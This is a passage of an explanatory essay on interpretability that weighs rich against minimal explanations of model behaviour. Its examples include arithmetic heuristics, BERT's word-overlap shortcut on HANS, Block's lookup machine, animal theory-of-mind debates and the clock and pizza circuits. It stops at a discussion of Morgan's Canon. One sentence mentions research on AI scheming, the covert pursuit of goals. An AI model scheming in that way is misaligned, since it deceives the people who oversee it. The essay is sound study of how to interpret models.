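# Interpretability evidence that distinguishes rich from minimal explanations of model behaviour

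## What separates a rich explanation of a model's behaviour from a minimal one?

A large language model is a neural network that computes how likely each possible word or word fragment is to come next in a text. Developers design the training procedure, but training sets the billions of numbers inside the network, and nobody writes down in advance how the network should reach its answers. Interpretability is the field that tries to work out afterwards how it reaches them. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) defines the field's mechanistic branch as examining the internal computations behind a model's behaviour, whereas behavioural work treats the model as a black box and studies only its inputs and outputs.

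A rich explanation of a model's behaviour attributes to it a general capacity that extends beyond the observed cases, while a minimal explanation attributes only a narrower mechanism that is sufficient for those cases. The distinction matters because very different computations can produce the same correct answer. For example, a model that completes "47 + 38 =" with 85 might be able to add, which is a rich explanation, or it might only have stored this particular sum, which is a minimal one.

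### From text to a prediction

Almost all current language models are transformers, a network design from 2017. A transformer first splits its input into tokens, which are words, fragments of words or symbols. Models differ in how they split numbers. *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues, 2024) reports that in Llama3-8B, an open model from Meta, every whole number from 0 to 1,000 is a single token. For such a model, "47 + 38 =" is four tokens, and 47 is one token rather than a separate 4 and 7.

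The model swaps each token for a list of numbers, the token's embedding, which is the same wherever the token occurs, and adds information about the token's position. From there on, each position has a running list of numbers, the residual stream, and every layer adds something to it. If $h_\ell$ stands for the streams after layer $\ell$, then, leaving out a rescaling step,

$$h'_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}), \qquad h_\ell = h'_\ell + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell)$$

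where Attn is an attention module and MLP a multi-layer perceptron. The numbers that the network computes for one input are its activations. The weights, which training has fixed, stay the same from input to input.

Only attention moves information between positions. Each attention module has several heads working in parallel. A head computes a query from the current position, and a key and a value from that position and each earlier one. It gives more weight to positions whose keys closely match the query, and adds the weighted sum of the values to the current position's stream. The model needs attention to add 47 and 38 because it computes its prediction from the last position, the "=" sign, whose embedding contains no information about either number.

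An MLP works on one position at a time. It multiplies the stream by a matrix of weights to get a longer list of numbers, passes each number through a nonlinear function (in the original design, one that turns negative values into zero), and multiplies the result by a second matrix to return it to the stream's length. The nonlinearity lets the layer respond to a combination, such as one number ending in 7 together with another ending in 8, which a weighted sum alone could not single out.

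After the last layer, the model turns the stream at the final position into a score, or logit, for every token in its vocabulary. A function called softmax then converts the scores into probabilities. If "85" has by far the highest probability, the model will almost certainly print 85. To produce longer text, the model adds the chosen token to its input and runs again.

Layers only add to the residual stream, so the final stream is the sum of the embedding and the contributions of individual components. This makes it easy for researchers to delete or replace a single contribution and see how the output changes.

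### Features, circuits and mechanisms

Neurons, the individual entries in these lists, make poor units of explanation because many of them respond to several apparently unrelated things, so researchers look for features instead. Barez and colleagues define a feature as a geometric structure in the activations, often a direction, that both predicts the presence of a concept and causally affects how the model expresses it. For example, a direction would qualify as an "ends in 7" feature if activations shift along it whenever a number ends in 7, and if altering the activations along it changes the last digit of the answer.

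Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) point out in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* that "feature" sometimes means the thing inside the model that carries information, which philosophers call the vehicle, and sometimes what that information is about, which they call the content. The claim that a model "uses the carry feature" could therefore mean only that some sums need a carry and the model gets them right, which is true of any competent adder. It could also mean that something in the network encodes the carry, which is a substantive claim that may well be false.

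A mechanism is the set of parts and causal relations that together produce a behaviour. A circuit is a proposal about a mechanism: a subset of the network's components, with the connections between them, that researchers think is responsible for the behaviour. In one common approach, researchers fix a set of prompts and search for the smallest group of components that reproduces the model's performance on them. This may show which attention heads and MLPs add numbers without showing how they do it. Nikankin and colleagues criticise earlier studies of arithmetic for tracing the flow of information through a circuit without establishing what the circuit computes.

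### Three ways to add two-digit numbers

The 90 two-digit numbers form 8,100 ordered pairs, and at least three mechanisms would add every pair correctly. The versions here are invented and much cleaner than anything in a real network.

One possible explanation of how a model adds two-digit numbers is that it has stored a table with an entry for each of the 8,100 pairs. Given 47 and 38, it finds their entry and returns 85.

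Another is a collection of heuristics, which are rules that give right answers over a limited range without computing what the task defines. Two such rules are enough to add any pair of two-digit numbers. The first gives the last digit of the sum, so a number ending in 7 plus a number ending in 8 gives a sum ending in 5. The second gives the sum's rough size, and could do so by sorting numbers into bands of five. For 47 + 38, the bands are 45–49 and 35–39, so the sum must lie between 80 and 88, and only 85 satisfies both rules. Tens digits alone would be too coarse, because a number in the forties plus a number in the thirties can come to anything from 70 to 88, which includes both 75 and 85. Two bands of five always leave nine consecutive candidates, no two of which share a last digit, so the two rules get all 8,100 sums right without ever carrying a one.

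The addition algorithm taught in school adds 7 and 8 to get 15, writes down the 5, carries the 1, and adds it to 4 and 3.

The table, the heuristics and the school algorithm all score perfectly on any test set drawn from the 8,100 two-digit pairs, however large it is. They give different results on inputs outside that range, such as 147 + 238. The table has no entry for this sum. *Representation in large language models* (Yetman, 2025) makes the same point with a multiplication table that stops at 12 × 12 and so has no entry for 13 × 12. The heuristics yield something ending in 5, because the last-digit rule still works, but the size rule has no band for either number, so the rest is guesswork. The school algorithm gives 385, provided that the network can apply the column step a third time. Developers who control the training data can also partly separate the explanations within the two-digit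 range by leaving out some of the sums, since a pure table will have no entries for them. This is harder with a model that has been trained on much of the internet, because it is hard to be sure which sums it has never seen.

The three explanations also predict different errors when a researcher alters the network's internals. If the network uses a table, erasing the entry for 47 + 38 makes that sum fail, while 38 + 47, a separate entry, stays correct. If it uses the two rules, switching off the last-digit rule makes every answer imprecise, and 47 + 38 could come out anywhere from 80 to 88. Switching off the size rule instead gives an answer that ends in 5 but might be 35 or 165. The school algorithm has an internal state that the table and the two rules lack, the carry. Holding the carry at zero would make every sum that needs one exactly ten too low (75 for 47 + 38) and leave the others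 correct. Of the 100 possible pairs of last digits, 45 add up to ten or more, so 3,645 of the 8,100 sums would be wrong and 4,455 would be right. No comparably simple change to the table or the two rules would produce that pattern of errors. This prediction rests on the strong assumption that a researcher can find the carry in the network and change it without disturbing anything else.

In 2024, Nikankin and colleagues compared much the same three explanations in four real language models and favoured what they call a "bag of heuristics".

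### A heuristic can have representations too

These candidates do not map neatly onto the older dispute about whether language models represent anything or merely retrieve what they have memorised. The algorithm would fall on the representing side and the table on the retrieving side, but Yetman's discussion shows why the heuristics do not clearly belong with the table.

According to Yetman, an internal state represents something if it carries information about that thing, the system can use that information, using it makes robust behaviour concerning that thing possible, and the state plays a causal part in the mechanism behind that behaviour. Yetman takes no position on whether these four conditions are also necessary. A state for "ends in 7" inside the last-digit rule could meet all four.

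In 2019, McCoy and colleagues showed that BERT, an early language model, often used a shortcut to judge whether one sentence follows from another. It answered yes if the first sentence contained all the words of the second. Yetman argues that whether BERT has a representation that it uses for this task depends on what counts as "robust" success. On the many datasets where the shortcut happens to hold, BERT succeeds across all sorts of sentences, and a state that tracks word overlap helps to explain why. Its performance collapsed on sentences that McCoy and colleagues chose to break the shortcut. Yetman concludes that robustness is relative to a task and an environment, so whether a heuristic involves a representation depends partly on what the explanation is meant to explain.

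That seems right, and it changes what we mean when we call a mechanism a heuristic. The label leaves open whether the mechanism has representations, but implies that any it had would be of word overlap rather than entailment, for example, or of last digits and size bands rather than a carry. The label also doesn't imply that the network represents the rule itself. In Yetman's example, a driver turns right whenever she is lost, simply because she finds right turns comfortable. She conforms to the rule "take every right turn" without having it in mind.

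### Two senses of "rich"

So far, "rich" has meant a more general computation. People also use richer descriptions that are psychological, such as that a model believes something, is planning, or knows its own mental states. Showing that a model uses a general algorithm is not enough to justify these descriptions.

Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, distinguishes algorithmic interpretability, which looks for the algorithms a system executes, from conceptual interpretability, which looks for the concepts active in it, and propositional interpretability, which looks for propositional attitudes, such as believing, wanting or supposing that something is the case. He argues that identifying a system's active concepts isn't enough to identify its attitudes. If the concepts *kill* and *humans* are both active, the system might be representing "kill humans"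 or "don't kill humans". Even a complete proposition could be a goal, a belief, a probability or a supposition, with very different consequences for what the system does next.

The same gap exists in arithmetic. Suppose researchers find the carry, change it, and see all 3,645 errors where the school algorithm predicts them. That would be excellent evidence that the model uses the algorithm, but it wouldn't show whether the model believes that 47 plus 38 is 85, since a pocket calculator also carries ones. If the model were continuing a story in which a child gets the sum wrong, it might compute 85 along the way and print 75. To say that the model believes the answer is 85, we would need to know how the rest of the network uses that 85, which evidence about the carry doesn't show.

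Finding that a model uses a lookup table would not rule out belief, any more than finding an algorithm would establish it. People believe that 7 × 8 is 56 because they memorised it. Chalmers allows that even a thermostat, whose mechanism is very narrow, plausibly represents the current temperature and has a target temperature as its goal, in a thin sense that does not require a mind. He also suggests that a network's weights would hold its dispositional beliefs, meaning those that are not currently active.

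In *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, Beckmann and Queloz (2025) argue that a network which replaces memorised cases with a compact general circuit has achieved a form of understanding. Their argument assumes that understanding is roughly the grasp of connections that unify many facts. On that view, the circuit is strong evidence of understanding. Someone who thinks understanding requires more can accept every measurement and still reject the conclusion. Yetman argues at length that language models have representations, but deliberately stays neutral on whether these amount to beliefs, knowledge or understanding.

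### Degrees and mixtures

Even in the computational sense, rich and minimal explanations are ends of a scale. A lookup table can generalise a little. Yetman discusses a translation system that groups words by the letter pairs they contain, so it puts the unfamiliar "kitty" with "kitten" and translates it as *chaton*. This is still a sort of retrieval, but it covers words that nobody stored. Conversely, the school addition algorithm includes a table, since a child who carries correctly must still have memorised that 7 plus 8 is 15.

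How rich a mechanism is also depends on the range of inputs considered. The pair of heuristics handles all of two-digit addition. It handles only a small part of addition in general, but so does a school algorithm limited to two columns. Researchers often set this range without noticing when they choose their data. If they judge a circuit by how well it reproduces performance on a given set of prompts, they have tested it only for prompts of that kind.

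A single model can also use several mechanisms for one task. It might have stored the most common sums, such as 50 + 50, and use heuristics for the rest. Barez and colleagues warn that an analysis can identify one real causal pathway and miss others that contribute to the same behaviour. Beckmann and Queloz therefore recommend asking which mechanisms a given model uses for a given task, rather than where language models as a class belong.

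For part of its training, a network can contain both a general algorithm and a table of memorised answers. In 2023 Nanda and colleagues trained a one-layer transformer on addition modulo 113, where totals wrap around as hours do on a clock. The network soon got every training example right but did badly on sums held back from training, as a lookup table would. After about 10,000 passes through the data, its accuracy on the held-back sums rose sharply to nearly 100 per cent. At various points in training, the researchers disabled the circuit they had identified as carrying out the general algorithm, to measure how well the network did by memorisation alone. They then disabled everything else, to test the circuit by itself. The circuit had formed before accuracy on the held-back sums jumped. The jump came while a training penalty on large weights was removing the memorised answers.

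## Does shared behaviour show a shared mechanism?

Nanda and colleagues' network got every training sum right both when it relied on memorised answers and after further training had removed them, so nobody could have detected the change from these sums alone. Yet people often infer mechanisms from answers. If a colleague multiplies two large numbers correctly, we assume she used much the same method as we would have. Much of the case for crediting language models with reasoning, or with an understanding of other minds, extends this inference from people to a new kind of system.

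### The argument by analogy

The argument is that humans do some task X using a mechanism M, and a model also does X, so the model probably has M too.

One example is theory of mind, the ability to attribute mental states to others. In a standard test, a child hears that Sally puts a marble in a basket and leaves, and that Anne then moves the marble to a box. A child who says that Sally will look in the basket seems to understand that Sally has a false belief. In *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models Part II*, Millière and Buckner (2024) describe how Kosinski gave such tests to GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, and found that it did about as well as nine-year-olds.

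Millière and Buckner point out that psychologists have reasons besides the test to think that people have a theory of mind. It emerges early, is specific to agents, and can vary independently of general intelligence. A child's correct answer is therefore good evidence of the capacity. None of these reasons is about GPT-3, which might have produced the same answer by interpolating between the many discussions of such tests in its training data.

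The premise that the model "does X" is ambiguous. It could mean that the model gets the published stories right, or that it gets any story about a false belief right. When Ullman made small changes to the stories that still required the reader to infer a false belief, language models performed much worse. GPT-3 did X only in the first sense, but the argument depends on the second.

Even with both premises in place, the conclusion depends on what else could produce X. If N is a rival mechanism, then

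$$\frac{P(M\mid X)}{P(N\mid X)}=\frac{P(X\mid M)}{P(X\mid N)}\times\frac{P(M)}{P(N)}$$

The left side is how much more probable M is than N once we have seen the model do X. If M and N would both produce X, the first fraction on the right is 1 and the observation does not change the odds. The table and the school algorithm both produce the same two-digit sums, so which is more probable depends entirely on the prior odds. With another person, shared biology and schooling make those odds fairly good. With a language model, it is much less clear what they should be based on.

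A more detailed description of the behaviour helps. In *Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models*, Sohail, Zhong and colleagues (2026) had people and language models play an employee in a 150-round game. In each round, the employee chose whether to work or shirk, and a computer-run employer chose whether to inspect. The researchers fitted four formal models of the player to the choices. "Influence play", in which players anticipate how their own choices will change the opponent's, was the best fit for both people and GPT-5, OpenAI's model of August 2025. GPT-5's average payoff did not differ significantly from that of people.

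That is better evidence than equal payoffs, because far fewer strategies would produce the same sequence of choices. The match is still imperfect. In simulations, influence play nearly matched how often people switched between options (48 per cent of rounds, against an observed 46) but underestimated how often GPT-5 did (43 against 53). A formal model of this sort is also only a rule for getting from past rounds to the next choice, and two players could follow the same rule by quite different means.

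### A machine that answers from a list

The philosopher Ned Block's *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981) describes a machine that converses just as a person would by looking up its replies. Its programmers list every possible hour-long typed conversation in which at least one party makes sense throughout. When a person types a remark, the machine finds the listed conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and prints the second line. When the person replies, the machine finds the conversations that begin with the three lines so far, picks one and prints the fourth. To make the replies convincing, the programmers might write them all as Block's Aunt Bertha would have.

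Block's machine would respond sensibly to anything, yet he says it has "the intelligence of a toaster". If it makes a clever pun, one of its programmers thought of the pun. Block was arguing against defining intelligence as the capacity to respond sensibly to whatever anyone says, and he concluded that intelligence also depends on how a system produces its responses. Ben-Yami replies in *Behaviorism and psychologism* that the machine is unintelligent because of its linguistic behaviour, not its internal processing. On either view, the machine is a problem for the argument by analogy, because it could converse for an hour without sharing a person's mechanism.

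Nobody could build the machine, though. Suppose, very conservatively, that the person could type any of 1,000 remarks at each turn. Then 30 turns would allow $1{,}000^{30}=10^{90}$ possible conversations, and the observable universe contains only about $10^{80}$ atoms. Llama3-8B, the model from the previous section, has about eight billion weights. If a network of that size converses sensibly through 30 unpredictable turns, it cannot have stored a separate reply for each branch. In the formula, $P(X\mid N)$ is therefore practically zero when N is a complete list of replies, so success over a large enough range of inputs is evidence against such a list.

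It counts against little else. A table of 8,100 sums would fit easily into a network of that size. Other mechanisms need far less room than a list and are still nothing like a person's. Block discusses one example, a program of about 200 lines by Joseph Weizenbaum that imitated a psychiatrist by spotting key words. If a sentence contained "father", the program's reply might be a question about what else comes to mind when you think of your father. Its rules worked on sentences Weizenbaum had never imagined, and people were remarkably easy to fool in short conversations.

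A tester can't catch out Block's machine with new questions, the natural test for rote learning, because its list already contains everything anyone could type within the hour. For questions about recent events, Block says the programmers could simulate a Robinson Crusoe who has heard no news for 25 years, or keep updating the list. But any table small enough to exist has gaps, and a tester who asks enough new questions will eventually find them.

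### A shortcut that failed on new sentences

In *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019) looked for such gaps in BERT, the early model with the word-overlap shortcut. BERT scored 84.1 per cent on a standard test of whether one sentence follows from another. For example, "The judge was paid by the actor" implies "The actor paid the judge". A model that used the grammar would answer correctly, but so would a model that answers yes whenever the first sentence contains every word of the second. The two models would give different answers for "The actor was paid by the judge", which contains the same words but does not imply that the actor paid the judge.

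BERT's training data contained little evidence against the shortcut. Among the relevant examples, 2,158 agreed with it and only 261 contradicted it. In 133 of those 261, the first sentence contained a negation and the second did not, so BERT could classify them correctly with an additional shortcut based on negation.

McCoy and colleagues built a test set, HANS, from 30 sentence templates with 1,000 examples each. It covers the word-overlap shortcut and two narrower versions of it: answering yes whenever the second sentence is an unbroken stretch of the first, and answering yes whenever it is a complete grammatical unit of the first. The shortcut gives yes for every example, which is correct for half of the templates. BERT was nearly always right on that half. On the other half it did far worse than the 50 per cent expected from guessing, and it scored 0 per cent when the second sentence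 swapped the subject and object of the first, as in "The judge called the lawyer" and "The lawyer called the judge".

These results rule out the hypothesis that BERT generally used the grammar of these sentences to judge what followed from them. The difficulty of the sentences cannot explain the pattern either. Online workers averaged only 76 per cent on a sample of HANS, but they did about equally well whether the right answer was yes (75 per cent) or no (77 per cent).

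The results don't show that the overlap rule was BERT's mechanism. A model that followed the rule strictly would score 0 per cent on every template where the rule fails. BERT scored 39 per cent on pairs such as "The actor and the doctor saw the artist" and "The actor saw the doctor", and 49 per cent on clauses introduced by "if" and similar words. BERT may have had a general shortcut with exceptions, as McCoy and colleagues allow.

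BERT may have had information about subjects and objects despite these failures. Goldberg had found that the same version of BERT did well at making verbs agree with their subjects, which requires telling subjects from objects. McCoy and colleagues therefore suspect that BERT had this information, but that training had not made clear how it bears on whether one sentence follows from another.

They then retrained BERT with 30,000 extra examples built like those in HANS, and it did very well on the test. To find out whether it had learned the grammar or memorised 30 templates, they left some templates out of the extra training and tested BERT on those. It did well on unfamiliar templates that began with adverbs such as "certainly" and "probably", but scored 0 per cent on one kind of passive sentence where the right answer was yes. The extra training still contained many passives where the answer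 was no, so BERT had probably learned a new shortcut of answering no to passives.

A test like HANS can refute the claim that a model is generally competent. It can also rule out a particular heuristic as the explanation of the model's behaviour, if the model succeeds where that heuristic should fail. But passing the test does not rule out other heuristics that would also pass, including those nobody has thought of.

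### Povinelli's logical problem

In HANS, the rich and minimal explanations predict different answers for some sentences. Psychologists faced a harder case when they asked whether chimpanzees understand what others see. *Vicarious representation* describes one experiment as central to that debate. A dominant and a subordinate chimpanzee compete for two pieces of food. Both chimpanzees can see one piece, but only the subordinate can see the other. The subordinate strongly prefers the piece that the dominant cannot see.

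The rich explanation is that the subordinate works out what the dominant sees. The minimal explanation is that the subordinate follows a rule about visible behaviour, such as "avoid food that a dominant is facing with its eyes open". *On Deflationary Accounts of Human Action Understanding* discusses the minimal explanation as "smart behaviour reading".

The psychologist Daniel Povinelli argued that experiments of this design cannot decide between the two. An animal cannot observe seeing directly, so if it attributes seeing at all, it must do so on the basis of some cue, such as the direction of the other animal's eyes. The rich explanation is then a chain:

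$$\text{cue} \rightarrow \text{“she sees the food”} \rightarrow \text{prediction of what she will do}$$

The minimal explanation leaves out the middle step and goes from the cue to the prediction. A behaviour rule can use any cue that experimenters provide to let the animal work out what its rival sees. This is the logical problem, and more experiments of the same kind don't remove it. If we accept Morgan's Canon, the rule against crediting an animal with a higher faculty where a lower one would explain its behaviour, we should prefer the behaviour rule.

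Call and Tomasello, quoted in *The Social Brain Is Not Enough*, reject the minimal explanation that chimpanzees only perceive surface behaviour and learn mindless rules about it, although they doubt that chimpanzees understand false beliefs. Critics have since compared research on scheming, the covert pursuit of goals by AI models, with earlier work on ape language.

One response is to remove the usual cues. In *Ravens attribute visual access to unseen competitors*, ravens that had learned to look through a peephole later hid food while they could hear, but not see, another raven next door. They guarded their food more when the peephole was open than when it was closed. No rule about a rival's eyes or posture could explain this, because no rival was visible. *Dogs do not use their own experience with novel barriers to infer others' visual access* reports the opposite result on a similar question.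 The raven result is impressive, but a determined sceptic could still propose that the ravens followed a rule connecting open peepholes with theft.

The raven researchers consider Whiten's "intervening variable" proposal the closest to a criterion that both sides could accept. Suppose that four cues each affect three behaviours, such as hiding food, approaching it and guarding it. An animal needs 12 connections if it has a separate rule for each combination, but only seven if all the cues feed into one internal state that affects all three behaviours. If the animal learns a fifth cue while hiding food and immediately uses it when approaching and guarding food too, that favours the single state.

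Researchers mostly have to infer such a state in animals from outside, but in a neural network they can look for it and try changing it. This makes the logical problem less severe but doesn't remove it, because a single state used in all three behaviours might represent an unobstructed line between the food and an eye rather than seeing.

### Does a different mechanism mean that the capacity is missing?

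The opposite inference is that if a model does not do X as humans do, it lacks the capacity that X was supposed to reveal. Block, whose machine is a problem for the argument by analogy, also gives an example against this inference. Suppose we met Martians, traded with them, read their journals and enjoyed their films, and then discovered that their psychological mechanisms were very different from ours. Block says it would be "crude human chauvinism" to conclude that they were not intelligent.

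A capacity is multiply realisable if different mechanisms can produce it. For example, a pendulum clock and a quartz watch both keep time. In *Bringing Comparative Cognition To Computers*, Voudouris, Cheke and Schulz (2025) identify a similar assumption, which they call the cognition thesis, behind research on animals, plants and slime moulds. It holds that cognition can emerge from many structurally different systems if their parts are arranged in the right way.

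We can accept that the Martians are intelligent without accepting that the list machine is. Block thinks some kinds of processing rule out intelligence, but no single kind is necessary for it. He says his machine lacks the required "richness" of processing, suggests that richness has something to do with applying abstract principles of learning and problem solving, and admits that he cannot say much more. This makes his argument hard to apply to a real network, which matches neither example.

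Millière and Rathkopf (2024) use the term "Type-II anthropocentrism" for the mistake of treating every departure from human methods as a defect. As *Deflating Deflationism* (Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues, 2025) describes it, people make this mistake when they take any substantive difference in strategy as proof that a model's solution is not general, even though the model does at least as well as the average human. The charge is fair when the difference is their only evidence. But some methods that differ from human ones do work on a narrower range of inputs, as a lookup table does compared with the school algorithm. A critic can therefore answer the charge by showing which inputs the model's method cannot handle.

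### Clocks and pizzas

The networks that learned addition modulo 113 are a good test because their method is hard to guess from how people do it. The inputs are whole numbers from 0 to 112, and totals wrap around at 113, so 100 + 20 gives 7. A person would add the numbers and subtract 113 if necessary, but Nanda and colleagues found that their network used trigonometry.

The network's embedding places each number $a$ on a circle, at the point $(\cos wa, \sin wa)$, where $w = 2\pi k/113$ and $k$ is a whole number. With $k=1$ the numbers go round the circle in order, like the hours on a clock. With other values of $k$ the sequence goes round several times before it has visited every point. To add $a$ and $b$, the network combines their coordinates by multiplication:

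$$\cos w(a+b) = \cos wa\,\cos wb - \sin wa\,\sin wb$$
$$\sin w(a+b) = \sin wa\,\cos wb + \cos wa\,\sin wb$$

This amounts to turning by the angle for $a$ and then by the angle for $b$. The wrap-around takes care of itself, since a full turn ends where it began. The network then gives each possible answer $c$ a score of

$$\cos w(a+b-c) = \cos w(a+b)\,\cos wc + \sin w(a+b)\,\sin wc$$

The score is highest, at 1, when $c$ is the correct answer. With a single circle, the nearest wrong answers would score 0.998, close enough to risk an error, so the network adds up the scores from several circles with different values of $k$. The right answer scores high on all of them, while a wrong answer that does well on one circle does worse on others.

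Zhong and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, called this algorithm the clock and found another one in similar networks, which they called the pizza. The pizza starts from the same kind of circle but averages the two points instead of multiplying their coordinates. The midpoint is

$$\tfrac12(\cos wa+\cos wb) = \cos\tfrac{w(a-b)}{2}\,\cos\tfrac{w(a+b)}{2}$$
$$\tfrac12(\sin wa+\sin wb) = \cos\tfrac{w(a-b)}{2}\,\sin\tfrac{w(a+b)}{2}$$

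The line from the centre of the circle through this midpoint gives half the angle needed, so the network has to double it. It can do this approximately with absolute values, because $|\cos t| - |\sin t|$ is close to $\cos 2t$. Taking the absolute value of the midpoint's first coordinate and subtracting that of the second therefore gives roughly $|\cos\frac{w(a-b)}{2}|\,\cos w(a+b)$. The same operation with the axes turned by 45 degrees gives the matching sine. The final score is approximately

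$$\left|\cos\tfrac{w(a-b)}{2}\right|\cos w(a+b-c)$$

The second factor is exactly the clock's score. The first depends on how far apart $a$ and $b$ are, which is unrelated to the answer. If the two numbers lie almost opposite each other, their midpoint is close to the centre and gives very little information about the sum. With $k=1$, the first factor for 0 and 56 is about 0.014, so every answer scores close to zero. With $k=2$, the same two numbers land almost on top of each other and the factor is nearly 1, so a pizza network, too, needs several circles.

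Zhong and colleagues found the clock algorithm in networks with ordinary attention and the pizza algorithm in networks whose attention weights they had held constant. Attention makes the clock's multiplications easier because it lets one input control how much of another passes through. Some networks ran both algorithms at once.

Whether a clock network and a pizza network share a mechanism depends on how finely the mechanism is described. Neither is a lookup table, since both compute sums that they never saw in training. Their representations are also alike, because both arrange numbers on several circles and pick out the correct answer with $\cos w(a+b-c)$. But their operations differ, because the clock network multiplies while the pizza network averages and takes absolute values. This difference matters for predicting what would happen if a component failed, but not for deciding whether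 the networks learned modular addition.

"The same behaviour" is just as ambiguous, because it can mean the same answers or the same scores. An error-free pizza network and an ideal clock network give the same answer to every sum, but their scores differ. In the pizza network, the right answer's lead over the others depends on $a-b$ as well as on the sum, while in the clock network it doesn't depend on $a-b$. A researcher could therefore tell them apart by recording all the scores, without examining the inside of either network.

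It would be odd to deny that these networks can add modulo 113 just because they use cosines and people don't. The human method is more general, though, because it also works modulo 114, while the networks' weights are useful only for 113.

### Fragility and training history

The same questions arise in a current dispute about whether language models have mental states. Grzankowski and colleagues call those who think it is appropriate to attribute at least some mental states to these models inflationists, and those who think it never is deflationists. They start from a view close to the argument by analogy, that if a system shows coherence, knowledge and apparent interest over a long conversation, we should treat it as having a mind unless we find special reason not to. They examine two kinds of reason that deflationists offer.

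Arguments from fragility have the same form as the case against BERT. A model with a general capacity should succeed on every task for which that capacity suffices. If it fails some of them, we should be less confident that it has the capacity. Grzankowski and colleagues reply that failures can have other causes. Models have struggled to count the letter "r" in "strawberry", but a model may receive the word as three tokens, such as "str", "aw" and "berry", and have no direct access to the letters, which is more like poor eyesight than poor reasoning. Voudouris and colleagues describe a similar case in animal research. Dogs did badly on an early test of whether they could track hidden objects, apparently because they were following the container that had held the reward. Later tests that avoided this problem suggest that dogs can track hidden objects.

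People also make systematic errors in areas where they are competent. When asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the Ark, many people answer "two", although they know it was Noah. Hardly anyone concludes from this that people cannot reason about the Bible. Grzankowski and colleagues compare this error with that of models that gave the stock answer to an altered version of a familiar riddle about a surgeon, although that answer no longer fitted.

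These replies are convincing when the failures are isolated. They are a much weaker defence of BERT, which was almost always right when the shortcut worked but got whole categories of sentence wrong when it didn't. Grzankowski and colleagues accept that a sufficiently catastrophic pattern of errors could be strong evidence against a capacity. But they deny that there is an easy way to say how much failure is too much, because that depends on how finely we define the capacity. On a demanding account of belief, for instance, a system that feels no discomfort at contrary evidence might not count as believing anything.

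Grzankowski and colleagues argue that explaining a model's behaviour as next-token prediction need not compete with explaining it as reasoning. They are responding to arguments from training history, which hold that a model is only predicting the next token, so we don't need to mention reasoning to explain what it does. But to predict the next word after "All men are mortal, Socrates is a man, therefore Socrates is", a model might well have to do some logic. Next-token prediction is also compatible with both a general theory of mind and superficial pattern matching, so knowing that a model predicts the next token isn't enough to determine which of them it has. Millière and Buckner use the term "Re-description Fallacy" for trying to settle questions about mechanisms by describing a model as a next-token predictor or a series of matrix multiplications.

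This reply works well against "it just predicts the next token", but not against "it says yes when the words overlap". The overlap explanation competes with the claim that BERT understood the sentences, and its predictions came true. Grzankowski and colleagues also argue for mentalistic explanations on the grounds that they predict new behaviour. If a model passes one false-belief test because it has a theory of mind, it should pass others. But this supports a mentalistic explanation only if its predictions are correct, and for the early models that Ullman tested they were not.

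The paper accepts that facts about training can undercut some claims about a model's mind. A model has read many human descriptions of conscious experience, which plausibly explains how it can produce such descriptions without having any experiences. The paper ends by defending modest inflationism, which allows attributing beliefs and desires to models in an undemanding sense but remains cautious about consciousness.

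### Does interpretability have to start from behaviour?

Behaviour often does not show which mechanism produced it, but Friedman and Duede (2026), in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, argue that inquiry cannot begin by looking inside the model. Researchers who look for beliefs in a model typically list features of beliefs, such as being mostly true, fitting together and guiding output, and then search for an internal state with those features. States other than beliefs may have them too.

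Friedman and Duede's main example is acceptance, a notion from the philosopher Michael Bratman. To accept something is to treat it as settled for the purpose of acting, whether or not you believe it. A lawyer might accept in court that her client is innocent while privately doubting it. Belief and acceptance both guide what someone says, and both have to be fairly consistent, but acceptance changes with the practical stakes, while belief is supposed to change only with the evidence. Friedman and Duede argue that to distinguish them, we have to vary the stakes and the evidence separately and observe what the system does. A classifier that predicts "true" or "false" from a model's activations was not designed to detect this difference.

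They support this with an argument that Krakauer and colleagues made about neuroscience in 2017. When weakly electric fish meet, they adjust their electric fields to avoid jamming each other. Researchers had studied this response by applying signals across the whole fish. They had to observe fish hunting to learn that broad signals mostly came from other fish and that prey produced narrow ones. Once they applied narrow signals, they found a filtering mechanism they would otherwise have missed.

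The work on modular addition also supports this point. Nanda and colleagues knew exactly what function their network computed before they tried to interpret its cosines. Nobody has an equally exact description of what a language model does when it gives advice.

But the example of acceptance is a limited objection to interpretability, because researchers can vary the stakes while recording activations. A state that changed with the stakes while the evidence stayed fixed would be a good candidate for acceptance. The objection applies to experiments with too little variety in their inputs. Friedman and Duede themselves propose combining internal methods with behavioural tests, though they think the internal methods will contribute less.

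They want behavioural tests that are "severe" in the philosopher Deborah Mayo's sense, meaning that the system would almost certainly fail if the hypothesis were false. No conversation of up to an hour could be a severe test against Block's machine, because the machine passes all of them. Severe tests are possible against mechanisms of realistic size, but designing one takes some idea of the rival mechanism. HANS was severe against word overlap because its designers had that mechanism in mind. Looking inside a network is one way to discover rival mechanisms that nobody had considered.

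For some purposes we may not need to know the mechanism. Friedman and Duede cite work by Geng and colleagues, who asked models for their opinions, for instance on banning single-use plastics, and gave them related choices, such as which cutlery to use. Both the opinions and the choices shifted after the models debated or read about the topic. A company deciding how long to let a model run unsupervised could use this finding without settling whether the model believes anything.

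The difficulty comes when the company wants to use the model somewhere new. Friedman and Duede concede that behaviour observed in one context may not carry over to another, and they regard the resulting slow progress as appropriate caution. Knowing the mechanism can sometimes speed this up. For example, someone who knew that a model added using the last-digit rule and the size bands would expect it to fail on three-digit sums before testing it.

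## Does parsimony favour the minimal explanation?

If a lookup table and an algorithm would both produce the answers we have seen, parsimony favours the simpler one. Psychologists who study animals have had a similar rule since the 1890s, when Conwy Lloyd Morgan proposed that we should never credit an action to a higher mental faculty if a lower one could account for it. Applied to language models, Morgan's Canon would make the minimal explanation the default and put the burden of proof on anyone who preferred a rich one. Whether this is reasonable depends on what "lower" and "simpler" mean, and the lower explanation is often not the simpler one.

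### What Morgan meant

Morgan thought his contemporaries were too quick to see reasoning in animals. Fitzpatrick, in *Against Morgan's Canon*, gives the example of a dog that learns to open a latched gate with its nose. The dog might understand how the latch works, or it might have tried various movements and repeated the one that opened the gate.

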